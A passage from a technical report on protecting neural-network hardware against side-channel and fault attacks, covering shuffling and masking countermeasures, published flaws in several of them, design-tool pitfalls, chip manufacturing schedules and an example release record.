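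The last weight remained a weak point when the attacker knew all the others. Recovering it took only 1,129 traces with blocks of four, because the final sum is the same in any order. For the same reason, an attacker who can set every input except one to zero can make the final sum equal to a single product. A team that relies on shuffling should therefore consider rejecting such inputs, an approach proposed in earlier work that Puškáč and colleagues cite.

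The overhead of hardware shuffling varies between designs. *ShuffleV* (2025) reorders instructions inside the processor and works with existing programs. It increased a neural network's running time by 0.39% to 9.91% with a two-instruction buffer, and by 3.88% to 25.83% with a four-instruction buffer. Narkthong and Xu give its area overhead as 23.4% more look-up tables, compared with 4.1% for PermuteV with blocks of four. PermuteV has a lower overhead but needs recompiled software, and its security tests covered one loop instead of a whole network. *BlackJack* (2023) adds hardware shuffling to a system with a small Arm processor, with reported increases of 0.56% in running time and 2.46% in area.

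### Masked inference

Masking offers a stronger argument for security than shuffling because each share is random on its own, but it usually adds far more overhead. *BoMaNet* (2020) presents the first neural-network accelerator with every operation masked. Masking increased its running time by only 3.5% because extra hardware did the added work in parallel, but the circuit was 5.9 times as large as the unprotected one. TVLA found no first-order leakage with 2 million traces.

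Ordinary addition took up much of that area. BoMaNet splits numbers bit by bit, so every carry from one bit to the next needs protection. A later design uses additive shares and a fixed modulus, like the masked weight of 23 in the earlier example, so the circuit can add up each share separately. According to *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, this took 34.2% fewer flip-flops and 42.6% fewer look-up tables, at a similar speed.

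The activation function still has to combine information from both shares. With a modulus of 256, for instance, numbers from 128 up represent negative totals, so −20 becomes 236. The two shares might be 200 and 36. Only their sum shows that the total is negative, so the circuit calculates the highest bit of the sum with masked logic gates, without forming the sum.

Dubey and Aysu compare several protected designs in *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*. The cycle counts are estimates because they scaled the running times to one network with 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

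| Design | Look-up tables and flip-flops | Clock cycles | Can run other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with bitwise shares | 17,457 | 420,000 | No |
| Circuit with additive shares | 10,644 | 410,000 | No |
| Masked unit with added instructions | 8,778 | 467,000 | Yes |
| Protected software on a microcontroller | Not applicable | 19.7 million | Yes |

In the third design, by Dubey and colleagues, a RISC-V processor controls a masked unit through five new instructions, and a programmer can turn masking on or off for each layer. It is a good compromise for a company that expects to update its model, because a new network needs only new software. It takes nearly as few cycles as the fixed circuits and about a fortieth as many as the protected software.

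Turning masking off in some layers saves time because the unit's two multiply-and-accumulate circuits can then handle two products at once. In a masked layer, each circuit handles one share. In the group's test network, with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and 10 outputs, masking every layer raised the cycle count from 4,997 to 10,150. Masking only the first hidden layer, which has 4,096 products, should add roughly 2,000 cycles.

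Which layers to mask depends on what the attacker already knows. Many companies take a public network and retrain only its last layers. The attacker then knows the early weights and can calculate the inputs to the retrained layers, so the team has to mask the retrained layers. If all the weights are secret, it makes sense to mask the first layer first, because attacks on the weights usually start there.

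The measured protection covers only certain attackers. In the input layer, Dubey and Aysu's circuit splits the pixels into shares but leaves the weights whole. They acknowledge that template attacks could exploit this, but they tested the circuit with CPA and TVLA. These results are not sufficient for a team whose requirement includes an attacker with a practice device, as in the camera example. That team would also have to mask the weights and carry out a profiled attack.

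Masking can also use too much energy to be practical. One protected chip design in *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* needed 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy. If inference accounts for a tenth of a device's energy use, that increase would raise the total by 45%. This might barely affect the battery life of a sensor that runs its network once an hour, but a camera that runs its network continuously would need a larger battery.

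More shares protect against attackers who combine several points of a trace, but *Double Strike* notes that masking overhead grows quadratically with the number of shares. Going from two shares to three could therefore more than double the overhead. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* proposes combining two shares with light shuffling, which adds less overhead. An attacker then has to find the right pair of points in each trace before combining them. A team that has already implemented two shares could try this before adding a third.

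## Testing the countermeasure itself

A countermeasure adds code or circuitry to a design, and usually new secrets, such as the order of operations, which ones the device skipped, or the random numbers that hide a weight. An attacker who learns these secrets can often undo the protection. Repeating the test that led to the countermeasure doesn't check whether an attacker can learn them, because that test uses an attack that ignores the countermeasure. Three published countermeasures, two for neural networks and one for a cipher, looked sound until other researchers found a weakness in each.

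### Random skipping in MACPruning

Ding, Gongye and colleagues (2025), in *MACPruning*, proposed protecting weights by leaving out part of the work. For each picture, the device ignores a random selection of pixels and skips the first-layer multiplications that use them. This adds less than 1% to the running time of MobileNetV2. The security argument needs four premises:

1. The attacker has to recover the weights in order, because CPA on 8-bit weights targets the running sum, which includes the earlier products.
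2. It is enough to protect the first layer, because the attacker needs its output to attack the second.
3. The network still gives mostly correct answers when some pixels are missing.
4. The attacker can't tell which multiplications a particular run skipped.

Ding and colleagues state the first three openly, while the fourth is implicit in their calculation. If the device uses each pixel with probability $p$, the $j$-th multiplication can follow any of $2^{j-1}$ combinations of earlier ones. The most common combination, together with the $j$-th multiplication itself, occurs in a fraction $f$ of the runs, and the number of traces needed grows by a factor $R$:

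$f = p \cdot \max(p, 1-p)^{j-1}$ and $R = \dfrac{1}{f^2}$

With $p = 0.5$, $f$ is 1/32 for the fifth weight, so recovering that weight takes 1,024 times as many traces as without protection. Each further weight takes four times as many traces as the one before.

They also considered a stronger attacker, who combines all the runs in which a multiplication falls at the same moment. Against this attacker, $R$ reaches 1,000 only at the 160th weight. MobileNetV2 has 864 weights in its first layer, and they estimated that a useful copy needs about 70% of them, so they still judged the model safe. But this attacker, like the weaker one, doesn't know which operations each run skipped.

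Measurements on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller matched the formula for $R$ closely. This is good evidence for the arithmetic but does not test the fourth premise, because the measurements assumed the same uninformed attacker. They also covered only the version that skips pixels purely at random. Ding and colleagues tested the accuracy and speed of a second version, which always keeps the most important pixels, but not its leakage. With 70% of the pixels in use, the second version cut the relative loss of accuracy on small colour photographs from 3.48% to 1.72%.

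The fourth premise was false. The program uses branches to decide whether to skip a multiplication. It takes one path for an important pixel, another for an unimportant pixel it uses, and a third for an unimportant pixel it skips. Each path has its own length and shape in the trace. Ding and colleagues counted the clock cycles of these branches as overhead but did not consider that the branches might leak.

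In *Double Strike*, Casalino and colleagues showed that traces reveal which operations are important and which ones the device skipped. The original code was not available, so they wrote their own implementation from the published description. The first layer of their test network had five neurons with 32 inputs each. They treated the first weight of each neuron as known and targeted the next seven, for a total of 25 important weights and 10 unimportant ones.

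| Test with up to 50,000 traces | Important weights recovered |
|---|---|
| Countermeasure off | 24 of 25 |
| Countermeasure on, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 |
| Countermeasure on, attack that uses the flaw | 24 of 25 (96%) |

The attack that used the flaw missed the same weight as the attack with the countermeasure off, so the countermeasure gave important weights no measurable protection. The researchers also unexpectedly recovered all ten unimportant weights. The processor also leaked information about a weight during the next multiplication, and each of these ten came directly before an important weight. They calculate that each additional unimportant weight before the next important one would double the number of traces needed.

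The 96% does not predict how much of a full-size model an attacker could recover. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew all the earlier weights when recovering each one, and they chose the important pixels at random. In a trained model these pixels are mostly near the middle of the picture, so a long run of unimportant weights would come first. The original code may also have leaked somewhat differently, although its published description includes the same branches. The result is still enough to reject the claim that protection grows exponentially from one weight to the next.

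Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches would not be enough, because the device would still skip some multiplications, and a skipped multiplication looks different in a trace from one that takes place. Important multiplications take place in every run, whereas an unimportant one with a 50% chance of being skipped has only about a one-in-a-million chance of taking place in all of 20 runs, so the important ones become recognisable over many runs. The researchers did not build and attack a branch-free version, but their argument is convincing for any design that saves time by skipping work. Replacing skipped multiplications with identical-looking dummy ones might help, but the device would no longer save any time.

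### How the order of a shuffle leaks

The weak point of shuffling is the program that creates the random order. *BlackJack* demonstrated this on a Cortex-M0+, a small processor with no division circuit. Its software divides by repeated shifting and subtraction, so the running time and power use depend on the numbers being divided. The researchers could use a single trace to identify the random number behind each swap and then work out the whole order. They concluded that shuffling in software gave no security improvement.

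One proposed circuit produces a shuffle's random order without division, but the evidence for its safety is limited. The test chip did not contain the circuit and used random orders calculated in advance. The traces therefore show how well an ideal shuffle hides the weights, and contain no leakage from the circuit. A separate check of the circuit with CocoAlma found no leaks. But CocoAlma is a tool for masked circuits, and the order of a shuffle isn't split into shares, so it is unclear what this result establishes.

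*BlackJack* also greatly overestimates how long an attack would take. It gives more than $10^{131}$ years for 128 shuffled products, assuming that the attacker must account for every possible order. CPA doesn't require this. The number of traces it needs depends on how often a product falls at a given moment, as in the MACPruning calculation. The circuit divides a loop into 16 blocks and always starts with the first product of a randomly chosen block. Each of these 16 products comes first in one run out of 16, so recovering it should take about 256 times as many traces as without shuffling.

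Attacking the unprotected network took 100 traces, so the estimate with shuffling is about 25,600. Collecting that many would take 26 seconds at the paper's assumed speed of 1,000 traces per second. The circuit can shuffle the neurons in the same way, which raises the estimate to about 6.6 million traces, or just under two hours. These estimates are rough and ignore any extra noise, and the experiments stopped at 1,000 traces, too few to test them.

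The protected Fisher–Yates method described earlier, by Puškáč and colleagues, uses secret multipliers instead of a new circuit. They measured only whether CPA could recover the weights, not whether the new order generator leaks. For the generator, they gave a theoretical argument that the earlier attack on the division no longer works.

A team that adopts the method should measure at least the timing of the routine that replaces the second division and the leakage from storing the order in memory. The routine subtracts a number only when an intermediate result is too large, and a compiler may turn this into a branch whose timing depends on secret values. The program also has to write the order to memory and read it back, and memory transfers are the main source of leakage on this kind of chip, according to *BlackJack*.

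The method may also be too weak for very small layers. A layer with 20 inputs has about $2^{45}$ possible sets of secret multipliers, and Puškáč and colleagues estimate that trying them all at one per second would take about a million years. For the seven inputs of their own test network, their formula gives only 192 sets, which would take about three minutes to try at the same rate.

A team can test an order generator by grouping traces according to the random choices the device made. In a test build, the firmware can report each choice after the recording ends. The tester then compares, for example, runs that swapped the last entry with the third and runs that swapped it with the fourth. If the groups differ, the choice is visible in the traces. The same test would suit MACPruning, where the tester would compare runs that skipped a certain multiplication with runs that performed it. Tests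 that vary only the input or a weight are not designed to find this kind of leak.

A failure doesn't prove that an attacker can undo the shuffle. The order changes on every run, so the attacker has only one trace to work it out from and can't average away the noise. The tester should also measure how often they can predict the order from a single trace.

### The random-number generator in OpenTitan's AES

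A masked circuit constantly needs new random bits, often hundreds per clock cycle. Physical sources of randomness are too slow or too large to supply them, so chips normally use a pseudo-random generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. OpenTitan's masked AES originally used several 32-bit linear-feedback shift registers (LFSRs) with a non-linear filter. At each step, an LFSR shifts its bits by one place and fills the gap with a combination of the others. It is small and fast, but anyone who knows its current content can calculate all its later output.

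The design passed its PROLEAD analysis, but outside researchers pointed out a possible weakness in this generator. An attacker could search for the content of each register separately (Cassiers, Masure and colleagues, 2024, *Randomness Generation for Secure Hardware Masking*). A 32-bit register has about 4.3 billion possible states, so searching ten registers separately covers about 43 billion states, while a joint search would cover $2^{320}$. An attacker who finds the states can calculate all past and future masks, which leaves the circuit as exposed as an unmasked one.

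The PROLEAD result was still correct, because predictable numbers can look random in a statistical test. It is less clear how easily an attacker could have used the weakness, because the random bits never leave the chip and an attacker sees only their noisy traces. Cassiers and colleagues consider attacks that recover a generator's state from such traces fairly theoretical in general. OpenTitan's designers nevertheless confirmed the vulnerability.

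lowRISC replaced the generator with one based on Trivium, a stream cipher with a 288-bit state, and ran all the experiments again before the tape-out of the first production chip. Cassiers and colleagues put the added area at about 1.8% of the masked AES core. That is a low price for removing the weakness, and much lower than that of correcting a finished chip.

A poor random number generator can break masking even if nobody predicts its output. In the earlier example, a device splits the weight 23 into 200 and 79, using a modulus of 256. Suppose the next weight is 5 and the device splits it into 56 and 205. If both inputs are 1, the first shares add up to 256, which counts as 0, and the second shares add up to 284, which counts as 28. This is the true sum of the weights, so the device has computed it unmasked. The same thing would happen on every run if each second random number were 256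 minus the first, even though each number on its own would look random.

Cassiers and colleagues looked for a similar problem in a masked circuit for the Ascon cipher. Of 166 LFSR designs, 13 produced related bits that could cancel the masks and expose data. A team that uses LFSRs therefore has to analyse the generator and the masking together, but can analyse them separately if it uses a cryptographically strong generator such as Trivium. A masked neural network depends on its random numbers in the same way, although these experiments covered only ciphers.

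### A checklist for new countermeasures

These cases suggest six checks:

1. Measure with the countermeasure off and on.
2. Test its source of random numbers.
3. Assume that the tester knows the design.
4. Try a second statistic.
5. Publish the code and traces.
6. Keep a test for every leak found so far.

For the first check, everything except the countermeasure should stay the same. Casalino and colleagues used the same weights and pictures, and tested the protected device with both an ordinary attack and one designed for the countermeasure, MACPruning. Without the second attack, MACPruning would have looked effective. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, designers can disable the AES masking when they build the circuit, but they must also choose a different circuit for the substitution step, so the two versions differ in more than the masking. It is cleaner to keep the same circuit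 and set the random numbers to zero. lowRISC's *Entity*, a documentation page for the original generator, lists an input for this purpose.

The random number generator in the laboratory may not be the one in the product. Vogel, in *[aes] Interface CSRNG through EDN*, a note on a change to OpenTitan's code, explains that the side-channel test platform had no room for the circuits that supply fresh seeds. The designers skipped reseeding there, which was sensible because reseeding with fixed values would have made the output repeat quickly. But such a test can't show whether reseeding works in the product. Fault tests should include the generator too. If a fault makes it produce the same number every time, a masked network still gives correct answers, so ordinary functional tests won't reveal that the protection is gone.

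A tester who knows the design should use that knowledge to work out how each of the countermeasure's secrets might show up in a trace. Ding and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the exact sequence of operations, but their calculations ignored what that attacker could learn from the branches. The second statistic should also suit the countermeasure. In the shuffled network described earlier, Anderson–Darling assessment detected leakage where TVLA had found none. Masking with two shares needs a second-order test.

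Publishing a countermeasure's code and test data lets others find flaws the designers missed. Casalino and colleagues released their implementation, analysis tools, traces and inputs, so anyone can check the 96% figure. Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes an open test catalogue that lets outsiders repeat published measurements and adapt them to other devices. A company that wants to keep its model secret can still publish traces of the same software running with random weights.

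### Regression tests for leakage

In software development, a regression test checks that an old error has not come back. lowRISC keeps its CocoAlma and PROLEAD set-ups in the same repository as the OpenTitan design for the repeat runs before tape-out. A team can set up similar tests for measured leaks by storing the inputs, probe position, analysis script and number of traces for each leak.

The team should also keep the faulty version. After replacing a leaky shuffle, for instance, it can measure the old and new programs in the same session, where the old one must fail and the new one must pass. The old program then serves as the known leak that Goodwill recommends for checking a set-up.

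Such a test can be short. If the old program reached a $t$ of 20 with 10,000 traces, 2,500 traces should still give a $t$ of about 10, well above the limit of 4.5. A device that runs 20 times a second produces that many traces in about two minutes. But a leak one fifth as large would reach a $t$ of only 2 and pass. The short test therefore shows only that the old leak has not returned at close to its old strength, and the team still needs longer measurements to look for weaker or new leaks.

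The team should repeat any surprising FPGA result before acting on it. lowRISC has found that slight differences between FPGA builds can make measurements inconsistent, so the latest edit may not be the cause of a changed result.

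## Why hardware and software are hard to revise together

A team may have a working countermeasure but be unable to add it to the product. The model, the firmware and the chip change at very different speeds, different people work on them, and a change to one can undo a protection in another.

### A new chip takes months

A team can retrain a small model and load it onto a device within days, but a new version of a chip takes months to manufacture. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) lists the dates for prototype runs at the manufacturer TSMC, in which several customers share a wafer to save money. For the August run in the 28-nanometre process, customers had to reserve a place by 27 April and deliver the final layout by 9 August. Tape-out was on 11 August, and shipment was expected around 1 November, 12 weeks after the layout deadline and just over six months after the reservation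 deadline. The schedule allowed about four months from tape-out to shipment for the April run in the 7-nanometre process.

A team that found a leak in November was too late to join the last 28-nanometre run of 2026. Tape-out was on 8 December, but reservations had closed on 31 August, before the August chips had shipped. Europractice does not accept backup reservations, so a team can't hold a place in case its first version leaks. If the intervals stay the same in 2027, a team that reserves on the day its first chips ship will receive its second version about six months later.

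Müller (2025), in *Automated Generation and Evaluation of Masked Hardware*, gives similar times for masked circuits: one to three months for development, three to six for manufacture and one to three for evaluation. One round takes 5 to 12 months. Tools that generate masked circuits automatically can shorten development but not manufacture, and their circuits are less efficient than hand-made ones.

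Each new version is also expensive. In Europractice's 2026 price list, a prototype in GlobalFoundries' 22-nanometre process costs €17,820 per square millimetre at the standard rate, with a minimum charge of €71,280 for four square millimetres. Mass production needs a separate set of masks, the stencils that transfer each layer of the design to the wafer. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a set at over $1 million for 28 nanometres and over $10 million for 7 nanometres, though these are older estimates and indicate only the scale. A repair that changes only the wiring can reuse some of the masks, but adding side-channel masking to a multiplier needs many new gates.

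Older processes are much cheaper. Ansell (2025), in *We're live!*, offered 1,000 chips of one design in a 180-nanometre process for $7,000. Manufacture still took 12 weeks (Ansell, 2026, *Run 1 Wafers Have arrived*). A team could test a masked multiplier this way, but the same circuit may leak differently at 28 nanometres. Sajadi, Zidaric and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Comparison and Improvement of Pre-silicon Leakage Analysis Tools*, say it is rarely feasible to make a test chip only for power analysis. They propose a faster way to find leaky gates in the netlist, using one run of a commercial power tool instead of thousands of simulated power traces.

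Many chips need a second version. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of survey participants working on custom chips succeeded with their first version, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure may be too low for small chips, because many participants design large processors and AI accelerators. A team can often add a security fix to a revision it needs for other reasons. But Siemens EDA's summary of the results, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which counts 320 participants working on custom chips, reports that most projects were behind schedule. A team that is behind schedule may be reluctant to add a countermeasure that needs new tests.

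The difference in speed also means that the chip designer must commit to a design before the model is final. Suppose a masked unit adds up products of 8-bit numbers in 24-bit shares. The largest product is 128 × 128 = 16,384, and the largest positive signed 24-bit number is 8,388,607, so the unit can always hold the sum of up to 511 products. If the model developer later widens a layer to 784 inputs, the sum may overflow. After tape-out, the simplest remedy is to limit the size of the weights during training, which may lower accuracy.

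### Measurements don't carry over between builds

An FPGA prototype lets a team measure a circuit months before the chip arrives, but the results may not apply to the chip. This is why lowRISC doesn't run fault tests on its FPGA prototypes. An FPGA stores its configuration in memory cells that a fixed chip doesn't have, and a pulse that flips one of them can change the circuit itself until someone reloads the configuration. Gates and wires also have different delays in an FPGA than in a fixed chip, so a pulse that causes a timing error in one may have no effect in the other. A team whose product contains an FPGA avoids this problem because it can test the hardware it will sell.

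lowRISC found that leakage measurements can also vary between FPGA builds, which makes it hard to improve a design step by step. The FPGA tools place and route the circuit again for each build, so a small edit can move parts of the circuit that the designer didn't touch. The traces don't show which part of the RTL caused a difference.

Placement can also change where the leak appears, as in the folding experiment by Liu and colleagues. A tester who left the probe in place after increasing the folding would have recorded almost no signal and might have concluded that the new build was safe.

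They also trained a classifier to identify which of four builds of the same network had produced a trace. With 1,000 traces from each build, it was right every time. The builds used different storage and arithmetic, so they probably differed more than two builds separated by a small edit would.

A team can measure how much attack accuracy varies with placement alone. It builds the unchanged design several times, with a different starting point for the placement tool each time, and attacks every build. If five builds give attack accuracies between 36% and 42%, a score of 38% for a modified design is no evidence of an improvement, but a score of 25% probably is. The baseline takes five times as many measurements, but the team can reuse it for later changes. Fixing the positions of blocks that haven't changed reduces the variation.

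### Design tools remove protections

Synthesis can undo masking without changing a circuit's outputs. Suppose a circuit splits a secret bit $b$ into shares $b_0$ and $b_1$, so that $b = b_0 \oplus b_1$. Part of a masked multiplication combines them with $a_0$, one share of another secret, and a random bit $r$:

$(a_0 \wedge b_0) \oplus ((a_0 \wedge b_1) \oplus r)$

A tool can save one AND gate by rewriting this as

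$(a_0 \wedge (b_0 \oplus b_1)) \oplus r$

The new circuit gives the same result for every input, but it calculates $b_0 \oplus b_1$, the secret itself, on a wire whose power use an attacker can measure. Masked designs often put a register after the term with $r$ to prevent this. But some tools also move registers so the circuit can run at a higher clock speed, which is called retiming, and this can bring the shares together again.

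Fault protection is vulnerable for a similar reason. If a designer adds a second copy of a counter and an alarm that compares the two, the copies always agree when no fault occurs. The tool can therefore merge them and remove the alarm as unnecessary.

The same RTL can produce chips with different resistance to attack, depending on the synthesis. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC to study this effect, and the study was published in 2024. BSI's *Security Evaluation of Hardware Design Synthesis* describes case studies on parts of OpenTitan in which badly chosen optimisation settings caused security problems. Fraunhofer AISEC's *New study on the synthesis of cryptographic hardware implementations* adds that retiming created leaks in a masked AES component.

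The study also found that protection against faults weakened sharply as the target clock frequency rose. The likely cause is that the tool adds parallel structures to meet the tighter timing, but Fraunhofer AISEC could not easily trace the effect to individual steps in commercial tools. If a developer chooses a larger network late in the project, the hardware team may have to raise the clock frequency to run it fast enough, which can weaken the fault protection even though nobody has edited it. The team should repeat the netlist tests whenever the target frequency changes, even if the RTL is the same.

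FPGA tools introduce leaks of their own. Gigerl, Pretterhofer and Mangard, in *Security Aspects of Masking on FPGAs*, tested a masked multiplication that a formal tool had verified as secure in a chip netlist. The multiplication contains the expressions $(a_0 \wedge b_1) \oplus r$ and $(a_1 \wedge b_0) \oplus r$, which a designer wants to keep apart. Each needs three inputs, and together they need only five, so the FPGA tool placed both in one look-up table with two outputs. All four shares entered the same table, and its outputs could depend on any combination of them until they had all settled.

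A t-test on 6 million traces found no leakage with this optimisation switched off, but the multiplication leaked with it on, which is the default. The tool merged the tables only when it assigned them to places on the FPGA, so a check of the netlist straight after synthesis would have missed the leak. A team that prototypes a chip on an FPGA could therefore spend weeks looking for a leak that the chip won't have. Gigerl and colleagues developed FENIX, a formal tool that checks the FPGA netlist and identifies the leaking wire. A designer can then switch off the optimisation for individual tables, which wastes less space than switching it off everywhere.

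OpenTitan places barriers in the RTL itself. lowRISC wraps critical gates in small modules called primitives, with instructions that stop the synthesis tool from optimising across their boundaries. In the example, a barrier around $(a_0 \wedge b_1) \oplus r$ would make the circuit calculate this term separately, so $b_0 \oplus b_1$ would never appear. The barriers work with different synthesis tools and manufacturing processes, and the tool can still optimise the rest of the circuit.

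The designers then use CocoAlma to check that the barriers are in the right places. By default, CocoAlma examines a netlist from the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, so a pass is weaker evidence about a chip built from another tool's netlist. For the AES substitution step, OpenTitan's partners have extended the check to the actual gate-level netlist.

Compilers cause similar problems in software. If firmware overwrites a picture with zeros after classifying it and never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the overwrite as unnecessary. In *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) found that compilers had removed 5 of 10, 11 of 30 and 2 of 5 memory-clearing commands from three teams' programs in a security competition. Teams that used clearing functions from cryptographic libraries avoided the problem. Ma and colleagues recommend using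 such functions and checking the compiled program.

A compiler can also undo masking through its choice of registers. Suppose a program splits the weight 23 into 200 and 223, because 200 ⊕ 223 = 23. If the compiler stores the second share in the register that held the first, the bits that change are the 1 bits of 23, whatever random number the program drew. The power use then reveals the Hamming weight of the secret weight. A programmer can prevent this by clearing the register between the two shares, but has to make sure the compiler keeps the clearing instruction.

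### Closed accelerators and compilers

A team that buys an accelerator often receives no RTL, and sometimes no source code for the compiler. The team can still find a leak by measuring the device. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* shows what an attacker could gain from such measurements. OpenVINO is an open-source toolkit that prepares trained models for processors and accelerators, mostly from Intel. The study simulated an attack on GoogleNet v1, an image classifier with 8-bit weights and about 6.8 million parameters.

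The simulation gave each bit of a product its own effect on the power use:

$L(v) = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s + \varepsilon$

Here $v_s$ is bit $s$ of the product, $\alpha_s$ is its contribution and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If every $\alpha_s$ is 1, this is the Hamming weight with noise. The attacker used CPA with 100,000 simulated traces per weight. The original network was right for 62.36% of test pictures.

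| Differences between bits | Leakage model in the attack | Weights recovered | Biases recovered | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Large | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Large | True contribution of each bit | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

In the second case, the copy was no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, probably because its biases were off by about 26,000 on average. Its weights were off by only about 1 on average, less than in the third case, where the copy worked well. Knowing how the device leaks therefore made the difference between a useless copy and a good one. An attacker can learn this by profiling a similar device, without the RTL, so keeping the design secret is weak protection.

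The study doesn't show how many traces a real accelerator would withstand. It simulated one multiplication at a time, whereas an accelerator performs many at once, and its traces were not measured on an accelerator. To use the attack on a real device, a team would first have to find out when the hardware processes each weight.

Fixing a leak is harder than finding it. OpenVINO is open, so a team can read and change the software that prepares the model, but if the leak comes from a register in the accelerator, only the chip's manufacturer can change the circuit. With a closed compiler, the team may not even be able to shuffle the order of operations. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier research on Vitis AI, a closed-source compiler for FPGAs, found leakage of the input class but could not compare design choices. Their own study could compare them because FINN is open-source.

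Masking and shuffling both depend on random number generators, which are another closed part. In the 2024 competition that Ma and colleagues studied, 18 of 27 teams used the generator on the vendor's chip, although the documentation had no details about the generator's quality. One participant asked the vendor how it worked and received only a partial answer. Across the study, 18 of 22 interviewees had done only rudimentary tests, such as checking that the first few numbers looked random.

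A team has the most influence over the vendor before it buys the accelerator. It can ask for leakage measurements, a way to set the order of operations, and permission to inspect the design under a confidentiality agreement. It can also check whether the compiler lets selected layers run on the main processor. If so, the team could run the first layer there with its own shuffled code, which also makes the later layers harder to attack. The main processor is slower, so the team has to test the speed of this arrangement before it commits to the accelerator.

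### Scarce skills and equipment

Few engineers can follow a leak from a measured trace through the firmware and the circuit to the model. Wu, Tarkoma and Morabito (2025) note in *Consolidating TinyML Lifecycle with Large Language Models* that machine learning on microcontrollers already requires knowledge of software, hardware and machine learning. Side-channel and fault tests also require knowledge of measurement technique and statistics.

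A study by Ma and colleagues suggests that these skills are rare. They examined entries to the 2023 and 2024 Embedded Capture the Flag competitions, run by the research organisation MITRE, in which student teams write secure firmware for a microcontroller and then attack each other's devices. The rules gave attackers physical access to the boards, yet only 17 of 47 teams had any defence against hardware attacks. Of those, 13 defended against side channels, 9 against fault injection and 7 against tampering with the connections between boards.

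Even these numbers may overstate how well prepared the teams were. The side-channel defences Ma and colleagues describe made password checks run in constant time, which does not stop power analysis. In 22 interviews, the main reason for missing defences was a lack of knowledge about hardware attacks. One participant did not know whether any defence against glitching existed. Another team gave up defending against side-channel attacks partly because it thought few opponents could carry them out.

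The participants were students, and none of the tasks involved protecting a neural network, so the percentages don't apply directly to companies. Professionals have more experience, but security was the main goal of the competition and is rarely the main goal of a product. So the study is reasonable evidence that a team can't assume its firmware engineers know these attacks.

Access to tools is also uneven. lowRISC finds laboratory set-ups difficult to master, and some of its specialised fault tools are available only to OpenTitan members at the Silver level and above. A small team can have its own engineers learn to run a leakage test on each build with a fixed script, and have an outside laboratory carry out the profiled attack and the physical fault tests once or twice per project. The team has to book the laboratory early enough to get the results before the design is final.

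### A worked schedule for one model and one chip

Suppose the company that makes the smart camera designs its own accelerator. It orders prototypes in the August run described above and plans to start mass production after testing them. The dates from 27 April to 1 November 2026 follow Europractice's schedule, except for 26 June. That date, all dates after 1 November and all the findings are illustrative.

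| Date | Milestone | Example of a finding | What can still change in hardware | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2026 | Last day to reserve a place | Simulated traces expose single weights | Any block | Change the number format |
| 26 June | End of RTL changes | CPA on the FPGA recovers first-layer weights | Last chance to add a masked unit | Prepare code for the new unit |
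| 15 July | Trial layout | Synthesis has merged two shares | Synthesis settings and barriers | Nothing useful |
| 9 August | Final layout | A simulated fault skips a layer | Nothing in this run | Check that every layer has run |
| 1 November | Prototypes ship | Traces reveal the class of a picture | The production version | Retrain the model |
| 15 January 2027 | Production tape-out | The order of a shuffle leaks | Last chance for small repairs | Replace the routine that creates the order |
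| 9 April | Production chips arrive | A better attack needs fewer traces | Only the next chip | Add shuffling or retrain |
| 1 June | Release | The fault test fails | Only the next chip | Add a check, or delay the release |

The right response to a finding depends on when the team learns of it. Suppose a tester can recover a first-layer weight with 400 traces. If the team learns this on 1 June 2026, the designer has almost four weeks to add a masked unit that has already passed its tests in another design. If the team learns it on 20 July, the designer can add the unit only by withdrawing from the August run. The next run still open for reservations tapes out on 10 November, which would delay shipment by three months.

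If the finding comes from a prototype on 1 December, the designer has about six weeks to add the unit to the production version. Nobody can measure the new circuit as a finished chip until April, so the company would be relying on simulations and FPGA tests when it ordered masks for over a million dollars. It might reasonably choose shuffling in software instead. If the finding comes on 1 May 2027, software is the only option left for the chips the company has already made.

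The developer can change the model later than the hardware, but still needs time to retrain it and repeat the leakage and fault tests before release. If retraining takes three days and the tests take two weeks, the developer has to start by 15 May to release on 1 June.

Late software fixes also depend on early hardware decisions. At 20 pictures a second, the camera has 50 milliseconds for each picture. If the network takes 40 milliseconds, a shuffling method that adds 10% brings the total to 44, which fits. If the network takes 48, the total is 52.8 and the camera falls behind. The firmware can shuffle the products only if the accelerator lets it set their order. The designer therefore has to provide the spare time and the adjustable order by 26 June, four months before anyone can measure the first chip.

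## Deciding on release and when to test again

Before release, someone has to decide whether the test results meet the requirement the team set at the start. That person needs a written record that identifies the exact files tested, because two builds of the same source code can leak differently. Since a version number isn't enough to identify a file, the team should also record its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if they do.

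### An example release record

This record is for the smart camera with a microcontroller. All the entries are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Camera security requirement, version 2 |
| Model | Version 3.2, 8-bit weights, file hash |
| Software | Firmware 1.4.0 and its hash; converter and compiler versions; compiler settings; debugging off |
| Hardware | Microcontroller revision B, board revision 3, serial numbers of the cameras tested |
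| Weight test | 50,000 practice traces and 1 million target traces; 3 of 100 weights recovered; limit 5; **pass** |
| Picture-class test | 9,000 practice traces, 1,000 new pictures; 19% guessed correctly; limit 15%; **fail** |
| Fault test | 1,000 effective pulses; 87% accuracy, 41 aborted runs; limit 85%; **pass** |
| Check of the set-up | The same probe and script detected the loading of the image |
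| Not tested | Laser faults; attackers with more than 1 million traces |
| Remaining leak | One trace gives some information about the class of a picture |
| Decision | Release for locked factory cabinets only; home version waits for a retrained model |
| Accepted by | Head of product security, 20 May 2027 |
| Next review | May 2028, or earlier after a relevant update or a better attack |

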